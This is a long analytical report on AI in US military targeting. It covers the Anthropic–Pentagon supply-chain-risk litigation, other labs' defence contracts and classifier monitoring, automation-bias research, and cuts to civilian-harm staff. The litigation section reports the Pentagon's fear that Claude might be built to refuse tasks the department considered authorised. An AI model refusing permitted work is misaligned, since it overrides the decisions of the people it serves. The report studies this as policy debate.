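The judges in Washington were much more reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon. In April they weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, as reported in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions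 "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, despite Anthropic's win in California. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). By 20 November, the full court had not announced a decision on the request. Morse expects it to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels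 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Both sides agree that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Anthropic is contesting the penalties, so even if it won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's two prohibitions.

### Terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. The terms published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allow use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates the safety software around them. The company expects to use its classifiers to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

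The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause prohibits little by itself, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI has argued that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later, looser directive would not change the contract's limits. If the wording does that, the limits in the 2023 directive would still apply to OpenAI's models despite Hegseth's rewrite.

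OpenAI revised the agreement in early March after public criticism. The new wording rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It addresses Amodei's example of purchased records better than the word "lawful" did. But it covers only intentional surveillance, and one of his concerns was that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user meant to collect. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further change to the contract before using the models.

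In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", although he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Other companies reportedly accepted similar terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to the "all lawful use" standard in February. Google's agreement, which journalists described in April, allows any lawful government purpose. It discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto operations. Most of the full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them clause by clause.

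OpenAI's deal casts some doubt on the Pentagon's explanation for excluding Anthropic. The deal lets OpenAI run and update safety software on a live system, which gives it more technical power to interfere than Anthropic had, yet the Pentagon accepted it. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more. They may also have cared less about the technology than about who decides which uses are acceptable, and OpenAI had largely accepted the Pentagon's standard.

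### Whether companies should set limits

The main objection to limits set by suppliers is that they are undemocratic. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide. Voters cannot remove Amodei. If his company may forbid the use of its software in autonomous weapons, another company could forbid the use of its software to defend a particular ally, and the public would have no more say in that decision than in Anthropic's.

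In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of this objection on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

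An emergency would make this uncertainty worse. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how it uses tools in a national security emergency. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules. Still, a crew facing incoming missiles has no time to call its supplier, so the supplier would have to agree to any exceptions in advance.

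However, refusing to sell does not give a company command of anything, because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere or build its own model. A manufacturer who warns an air force that an engine fails above a certain altitude is giving it information it needs. Amodei described his proposals in much the same way, as drawn from Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That defence suits the weapons limit best, because that limit depends on how reliable the model is and could end when the model improves. The surveillance limit involves a judgement about what a government should be allowed to know about its citizens, and a company's engineers have no special authority on that question.

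Supporters of company limits also argue that "lawful" is a weak standard when few laws apply. No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main restrictions are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore agrees in advance to much of what the Pentagon later decides to allow. Courts can enforce the law of war and the Constitution only when a case reaches them, and cases about secret operations seldom do.

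The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. But a department that chooses not to use a weapon today can reasonably refuse to promise a supplier that it never will, especially if a rival might field one first.

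### What a supplier can see

Anthropic could not have enforced its prohibitions by watching for breaches, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. The company would probably learn of a forbidden use only from a journalist, an insider or another contractor.

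An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another software supplier. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it, but he still cited the episode in his memo as a sign of hostility. This gives suppliers a good reason not to ask about how their models are used, even when the question is whether the model can do the job.

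OpenAI's classifiers should reveal more, but they examine requests and answers rather than how the answers are used. If an analyst asks a model to find air-defence vehicles in a satellite image, the request looks the same whether a commander will check the answer or another program will send it straight to a drone. Keeping the model off the drone does not solve this. CSIS has pointed out that software on a distant server can pick targets for simple drones.

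Better monitoring would also make a supplier look more threatening to the Pentagon. Lin rejected the Pentagon's original fear largely because Anthropic had no way to monitor the system's use or interfere with it. A company that could read every prompt and cut off a suspicious user would be a much stronger check, but the Pentagon would have better grounds to worry about losing access in combat. An inspector general with access to the same records could investigate breaches without giving a private company the power to cut off the military's access.

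### A weak replacement for public rules

One clear advantage of supplier limits over the Pentagon's internal reviews is that disputes over them have given the public more information. The lawsuits put emails, draft justifications and an account of a meeting with the defence secretary on the public record, while the Pentagon discloses very little about its senior reviews. A company's refusal to accept the "any lawful use" rule gave many people outside government their first chance to object to it.

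But a supplier has influence only while it is hard to replace. In February Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. In April, when one court had suspended the designation and another had left it in force, the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. A company with a much better product may therefore keep some bargaining power after a public quarrel, though it could lose that power within months if a competitor catches up.

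The penalties also affect companies outside the dispute. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million its agreement could have brought in. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate about dangerous uses. In terms of Feaver's model, Hegseth increased the punishment that every supplier following the dispute could expect for refusing.

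Limits in contracts could take the place of laws if members of Congress assumed that the companies had dealt with the problem. There is little sign of that so far, and the dispute has drawn attention to proposals for putting similar limits into law. The more immediate problem is that a contract binds only the parties to it. As the Pentagon replaces Claude, Anthropic's two prohibitions stop applying, and the limits on the next model depend on what its maker was willing to ask for.

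## Human approval of targets under time pressure

Pentagon officials point to human approval as the safeguard when software helps choose targets. That approval matters a great deal for targets recommended by the Maven Smart System, because Maven does not need senior review and the companies behind its language models can see little or nothing of how the military uses them. In September, witnesses told Congress that a person's approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

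### From nomination to assessment

American forces prepare deliberate targets in advance, sometimes over months. Dynamic targets appear when aircraft are already in the air, so people have to complete much the same steps in minutes. A hypothetical target is a warehouse near a port where an enemy may be storing attack drones.

First, an analyst nominates the warehouse, proposing it as a target and explaining what destroying it would achieve. In the past, the analyst might have watched drone video for hours to find it. Maven's computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, now put a yellow box around possible targets on the screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

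Language models also help nominate targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can ask them for lists of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. But according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists, and a company official called this their chief worry.

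Next, someone has to verify that the warehouse holds drones, that it is a lawful military target, and that it is not on the no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places. Maven can put intercepted messages, images and old reports on one screen, and a language model can summarise them. The summary saves reading time, but it might omit the one report that the drones were moved last month. The person checking would notice the omission only by opening the originals.

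Specialists then estimate the collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. They consider whether a smaller bomb, a different angle or a night attack would endanger fewer people. The American method has five levels of analysis, and specialists can stop once they find an acceptably low risk. If the risk stays high, the decision may have to go to a more senior commander. Maven can display civilian populations alongside the target, but the estimate will be wrong if nobody has recorded the families living next door.

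A military lawyer advises on whether the strike would be legal, including whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. AI has begun to assist with this step too. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee that AI agents on GenAI.mil, a separate platform, give staff real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict.

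A commander with the necessary authority then approves, postpones or refuses the strike. Maven ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as flying time and fuel, and a user can order the attack in the same program. Stanley has said this work used to require eight or nine systems. Copying a target from one system to the next wasted time and could introduce errors, but it may also have given another person a chance to question the target.

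During a strike, a pilot who sees a bus pull up at the target may still be able to abort, but a ship's crew that has launched a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away will probably not see the bus at all.

Finally, analysts assess what the weapon hit and whether to attack again. Klare reports that the software can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that if the same data systems inform both the decision and the assessment, the military may confirm its own assumptions. If a database wrongly lists the warehouse as a drone store, the damage report may record a destroyed drone store. To discover the mistake, someone would need other evidence, such as photographs of the rubble or a call from the owner.

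### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The largest test of this process so far is the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. It lists seven types of target, including air defences, naval targets and command centres. These total about 7,500, leaving some 5,500 targets without a description.

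Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling all 13,000 strikes, and says Maven has more than 50,000 users. He does not estimate how many of the targets the software found first and how many were already on human analysts' lists.

People also often cite a figure of 1,000 targets on the first day, which counts targets that American forces struck. It is sometimes cited as though AI had chosen them all. The figure comes from fact sheets and statements by US military units, which Defense One (2026) reported at the time. The claim about AI comes from The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*. Two people familiar with the system told the newspaper that Maven, with Claude inside it, had suggested "hundreds" of targets during planning, with coordinates and an order of priority.

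The Post also credited AI with helping the military strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Just Security later wrote that the United States had "selected" more than 1,000 targets during the first 24 hours, which suggests that the military chose the targets that day as well as bombing them. The original reporting supports a smaller claim, that software proposed hundreds of targets before the war and helped forces strike about 1,000 once it started.

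General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against that set of targets (U.S. Army, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). People had probably examined many of the first day's targets long before the attack. Caine later said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*), or about 105 a day. The people approving strikes had the least time for these dynamic targets.

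Official claims about speed don't show how much time people had to examine the evidence before approving a strike, or how much they spent. Stanley's statement says the software cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next page that it cut the time to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. He may be describing different tasks, such as finding an object in the data and agreeing on a plan to attack it.

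### Minutes per target

The military has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran. As a rough illustration, if 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift without a break, together they would have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day to review targets.

| Targets in a day | Minutes each, with one review | Minutes each, with three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the first day) | 14.4 | 4.8 |
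| 342 (the average over 38 days) | 42 | 14 |
| 105 (average for dynamic targets alone) | 137 | 46 |

The staffing figures are hypothetical, and the first row overstates the time pressure if reviewers had already studied the targets. With 60 days to prepare, the same 20 people could have spent more than 14 hours on each of 1,000 targets. But those reviews could be out of date by the last day, since in two months a family can move into an empty building or an army can convert a barracks into a clinic. Reviewers would still need to check for changes that day, and 14.4 minutes per target is enough time to study a recent photograph but not to send a drone to take one.

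The last row is an average, but dynamic targets come in bursts while aircraft are overhead, so reviewers will at times have less time per target than it suggests. If ten of the reviewers are on duty and 30 targets appear within an hour, each target gets 20 minutes of one reviewer's time, or less than seven minutes per review if it needs three. A missile launcher may drive away in five minutes however many reviewers are free. The commander can decide beforehand how much evidence would justify a quick strike, and let the launcher go if the evidence falls short.

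Some of the time AI saves does not come from human review. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, cites a general who said AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns sooner about a missile battery is safer, and nobody has to approve a strike any faster. Figures for the whole targeting process usually combine such savings with any reduction in review time, so a shorter process is not in itself evidence of careless approval.

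### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Human reviewers are supposed to catch both kinds, so psychologists have studied what makes people more careful.

In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces errors in using automation. Volunteers performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong instructions. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. This fits Tetlock's view that accountability works best when it starts before people make up their minds. It also suggests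 that superiors should ask about accuracy as well as the number of targets struck.

In a related experiment the same year, Skitka and her colleagues compared people working alone with crews of two. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. Some pictures hid part of the aircraft.

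In most rounds the participants then received advice and could change their answers. The advice supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course could therefore make some users worse at checking AI if it teaches them what the software can do but not how it fails. Stanley reports that GenAI.mil has more than 1.2 million users and has trained more than 30,000 people, about one for every 40 users. Maven's users may get better training, but he gives no training figures for them in his statement.

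In May 2025, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

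Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Even the cadets' rate would matter to a command that checks hundreds of recommendations a day.

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", meaning the rejection of correct AI advice, in about 45% of rounds in both groups. This figure probably overstates people's distrust, because it appears to include every round in which the AI was right and the person kept their first answer, even if that answer was already correct. Only about half the advice was right, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. In most of those rounds, the person's first answer probably already matched the AI's.

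Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing. This is sensible if the adviser really was tested extensively. But a weak test programme can do harm long after a system enters service, because well-trained officers may trust the software based on tests that were too easy.

The study can't show that military training caused the difference, since the cadets already knew more about AI and were better at the task. They were also calm and looking at a picture they could check. An officer approving a strike on the warehouse may be tired and may have nothing to compare the recommendation with. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it provides little evidence about targets or warnings that the software never shows.

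Better software can make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Defense One describes similar concerns about language models. Researchers at Wharton found in January that users spent less and less time checking the output, and relied on it even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton study in February found that a flattering chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring its own staff for such effects.

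### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The automation errors that killed three allied airmen in 2003 involved much simpler software. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It also sent a signal that should have made the jet identify itself as friendly, but got no answer.

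According to the British military's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less about other aircraft in the area than they should have. Ten days later, a Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

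Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as cascades of human and machine failures, made worse by an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings. The missing communications mattered as much as the software, because with a working link to headquarters the crew might have learned that friendly jets were returning. They could not have waited long for an answer, though, since a real missile would have hit them. The best time to fix the problem was therefore before the battery went on duty.

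People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training people only to distrust software could therefore lead to more deaths like these. Operators also need to know when the software's information is better than their own.

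### Targets and options that never reach the commander

Automation bias affects how people judge the recommendations they see. A ranking program can also influence a decision by leaving options out. If Maven shows a commander the ten most valuable targets near a port, the commander may carefully reject three of them without learning that the eleventh was easier to strike and had no civilians nearby.

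Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, treats this as a separate problem. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues that teaching officers to be sceptical does not help them choose an option they never see. The Patriot crews had contradictory information but gave it too little weight, whereas a commander whose software has filtered out the alternatives may have none to consider.

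Talbert saw a version of this in a training exercise. His team was playing the enemy and used AI to watch hotel surveillance cameras for a man on the other side. The man left through a side door with his head lowered and a simple disguise, and the software moved that camera down its list. After another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the video and recognized him by his uneven walk. The software had not malfunctioned, and without the second sensor nobody would have had a reason to look.

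Every staff has to filter information, with or without AI. A general in 1991 also saw only the targets that officers chose to put forward. But a general can ask officers what they left out and why, while a program may discard thousands of possibilities without recording a readable reason. If every headquarters uses the same program, they may all miss the same option.

Talbert wants military doctrine to require software to display competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even when this slows the decision. He would also keep the person who finds a target separate from the one who authorises the strike, and hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. Before a strike, the decision-maker would have to explain in one sentence why the target qualifies. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because most people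 will accept a recommendation if challenging it takes five clicks and accepting it takes one.

Talbert admits that these measures need staff and time, and that soldiers under pressure may turn the one-sentence reason into a stock phrase. He would relax some of the measures for missile defence. Hiding the confidence score probably takes the least staff and time, since the analyst has to look at the image anyway. Separating the two roles takes more, and it helps less if the second person looks at the same screen.

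A bipartisan House bill from July would address that weakness by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Verification could take too long for a launcher that is about to leave, but for the warehouse it might require only a phone call to someone who knows the port. The rule would not reveal the eleventh target, because commanders can verify only the targets the software shows them.

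### Making the important choices earlier

Some critics think less effort should go into preserving human approval. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm in combat, because the person has little time, may be frightened or exhausted, and often has no more information than the machine.

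In Santoro's example, a report links a threat to a white van, and a soldier then sees a white van that may carry explosives or a family. Defenders of human control say only a person can judge the context, such as how the van moves and what is normal on that street. Santoro replies that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model. If the situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive operational data, he sees no reason to expect one soldier under pressure to do better.

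Santoro wants leaders to use doctrine, rules of engagement and law to decide in advance how to balance the risk of attacking a harmless van against the risk of letting a dangerous one through. Engineers would then build that balance into the system. People in the field would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unexplained rise in strikes on vans, rather than second-guess each decision.

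In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake to defend human decisions in ground combat. In 2009 he led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the evidence. But he argues that machines calculate probabilities and cannot judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

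Ramos's story partly supports Santoro's argument, because an experienced officer with elite troops and several sources still made the wrong decision. It does not show that a machine would have done better with the same reports. Ramos also told his commander at once that he was responsible for the decision. Santoro would instead extend responsibility to designers, buyers and commanders, according to whether each made an honest mistake or was negligent. That is fair in principle, but it faces Thompson's problem of many hands.

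The weakest part of Santoro's argument is the assumption that the person approving a strike knows no more than the software. When that is true, he is probably right that the approval adds little. But an approver can sometimes get new information by asking a pilot to look again or calling a unit on the ground. Waiting is also an option. A soldier who cannot tell what is in an unusual van does not need to identify the contents better than a model would if he can stay behind cover for another minute.

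Moving judgement into the design stage also requires someone to examine the design. Maven is exempt from senior review, so relying less on human approval would mean depending more on a stage with fewer formal checks. Design review and human approval catch different mistakes. Engineers can correct a system's tendency to confuse lorries with launchers before a war, but they can't know that a family will move into a warehouse the night before a strike.

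### Whether faster targeting spares civilians

Supporters of Maven argue that it can make strikes more careful as well as faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in a March interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. An analyst who has the intercepts, a recent image and a map of nearby homes on one screen can check more in ten minutes than one who must walk between terminals.

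The benefit to civilians depends on how the military uses the time it saves. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If the older cell spent 3% of its time on analysis, which is Cukor's rough figure, its 2,000 people did the equivalent of 60 people analyzing full-time. Twenty people would have only a third as much time for analysis, even if the software did all their data collection. The software may do some of the analysis well, but in this comparison most of the time saved was used to reduce staff.

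In Iran, the military used at least part of the gain to strike more targets. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He said operators have very little time to review them, and he believes leaders have confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory.

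Time pressure may grow as a war continues. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks commanders have worked through much of their prepared list and start asking how fast their staff can find more targets. O'Connor cites reports that by July the head of Central Command had told Washington the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Targets found at that stage have had less preparation than the first ones and may be less valuable, so commanders have more reason to examine them closely before approving them.

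Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's computer vision reduced civilian harm in its early years. *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, analysed American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced the technology in December 2017. Civilian harm there increased, but the military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, and the first Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. The increase may therefore have had other causes.

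Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, who lost an arm, said the vehicle was carrying farm workers home. His two friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection gave the commander another decision to make during the raid, but the software could not identify who was in the vehicle.

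Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it only copies existing tasks. He said militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them. One such feature could warn a reviewer that the latest image of a building is six months old. The reviewer could read the warning in a few seconds and would know what to check first.

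## Military lawyers and civilian-harm staff

A warning that an image of a building is six months old is useful only if someone can find out what has happened to the building since. In the American military, this work was increasingly done by civilian-harm specialists, who joined the lawyers already advising commanders on strikes. Since early 2025, the Pentagon has lost most of those specialists, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has dismissed two of the military's most senior lawyers.

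### What the advisers add

When a commander considers a target such as the warehouse near the port, a military lawyer, or judge advocate, adds legal advice to the information that Maven shows. Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) explains that the commander can override this advice but risks legal trouble by doing so. Federal law forbids Pentagon staff from interfering with the independent advice of each service's top military lawyer, the judge advocate general.

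Civilian-harm staff mostly supply facts. Some map where people live and which services they depend on, according to *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a Just Security article from the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for this kind of work. Such a map might show that the power line beside a targeted warehouse also powers a hospital's water pumps. Others update the no-strike list, argue against a proposed target as a "red team", or study past strikes to find out what went wrong.

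Civilian-harm staff do most of their work long before a strike. Former staff told ProPublica in March that under the old system they would have started mapping civilian life in Iran months before the war, as soon as commanders began planning for one. A commander chasing a mobile launcher would not have to wait for that map, although a red team that questioned the target could still delay the strike by minutes.

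### The 2022 plan and the laws behind it

The Pentagon created most of these jobs after a series of deadly mistakes. In 2015 an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan for more than an hour and killed 42 people, because the strike team mistook the building for a Taliban target. In August 2021 a missile killed an aid worker in Kabul and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. A year later, under Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, the Pentagon issued its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan.

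The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. It called for specialists at the combatant commands, new doctrine, training in recognising one's own biases, and a single database of civilian-harm incidents. It also led to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office near the Pentagon that provides training, research and extra analysis to commands.

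About 200 people worked on the civilian-protection programme, roughly 30 of them at the center, according to ProPublica. The Center for Civilians in Conflict gives a lower figure of more than 160 people hired by the end of 2024. Officials estimated the total cost at about $80 million, according to a ProPublica investigation carried by Defense One, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is more than 600 times that amount.

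A secretary can drop an action plan, but the law requires two parts of this one. A 2018 statute requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The Pentagon wrote that policy in 2023 as Instruction 3000.17, which sets out how commands should prevent, assess and respond to civilian harm. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023 requires the secretary to operate the center and lists nine purposes for it.

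### The inspector general's evaluation

In an evaluation published in May, the DoD Inspector General (2026) examined all 133 actions. The team worked from October 2024 to September 2025, so it saw the programme before and after Hegseth took office. It visited the center and the Joint Special Operations Command and met nine outside groups.

By February 2025 the programme had made considerable progress. The main text of the evaluation rates seven of the 11 objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete, though its appendix lists six and five. The Joint Staff had updated its targeting doctrine, and five of the ten commands had drafted their own policies.

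The programme also had problems that Hegseth did not cause. Fourteen parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out. The database was due to enter service in October 2025, but testers found it unusable.

The Joint Staff standardised the words intelligence staff use to express confidence, but not how much confidence a commander needs before attacking a target. This unfinished task is especially relevant to AI, because if software gives a warehouse a confidence score of 80%, one command could treat that as enough while another asks for more evidence. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for standard wording.

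In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped anyway. By September 2025 the steering committee had not met for nine months, and the Army had halted all its civilian-harm work, including funding for the database and for red-team instructors. One command had given up most of its specialists and their duties by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a program that might soon change.

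Uncertainty about the programme's future was therefore enough to stop much of it, without a formal order that Hegseth would have had to defend. The Pentagon was more open about the center, asking Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law requiring the center, but the law remains in force.

The evaluation concludes that the Pentagon "may not comply" with Instruction 3000.17, and therefore with the 2018 law, because it lacks the people and tools it needs. The center also lost the database it was supposed to use for three of its nine legal purposes.

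Critics went further and accused the Pentagon of breaking the law. The Just Security article says the inspector general found that it was doing so, and Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, made the accusation to the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, at a hearing. Army Times reports that Driscoll suggested some of the disruption came from reorganisation rather than an attempt to scrap the programme.

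Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the main recommendation, to write a plan for complying with both laws. He argued that the Pentagon already complied because it had named a senior official and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the laws also require the official and the center to do specific work. The inspector general's argument is stronger, because under Colby's reasoning a center with two employees and no work would comply.

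The Joint Staff objected to a recommendation that it help commands "expedite" their guidance and training. It warned that rushing its five-phase process for learning lessons could make the results less thorough. This concern is reasonable and applies equally to testing weapons. The inspector general listed both recommendations as unresolved.

### How many people are left

The evaluation does not count the remaining staff, so staffing figures come from officials, lawmakers and journalists. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased annual report that contains the center's own numbers. *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on civilian harm war in Iran* (2026), from Sen. Luján's office, adds that the cuts eliminated the civilian-harm office at the Joint Special Operations Command and removed specialists from teams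 that develop targets.

| Office | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | The Intercept |
| Joint Special Operations Command | 3 | 0 | ProPublica and Sen. Luján's office |

It is uncertain how many civilian-harm staff Central Command started with. Defense One gives 16 and says the command considered nine the minimum it needed. The 16 may include vacant posts. ProPublica reported in March that the command had refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran war. But The Intercept still put the number at one in July, so the extra people may have been temporary or part-time.

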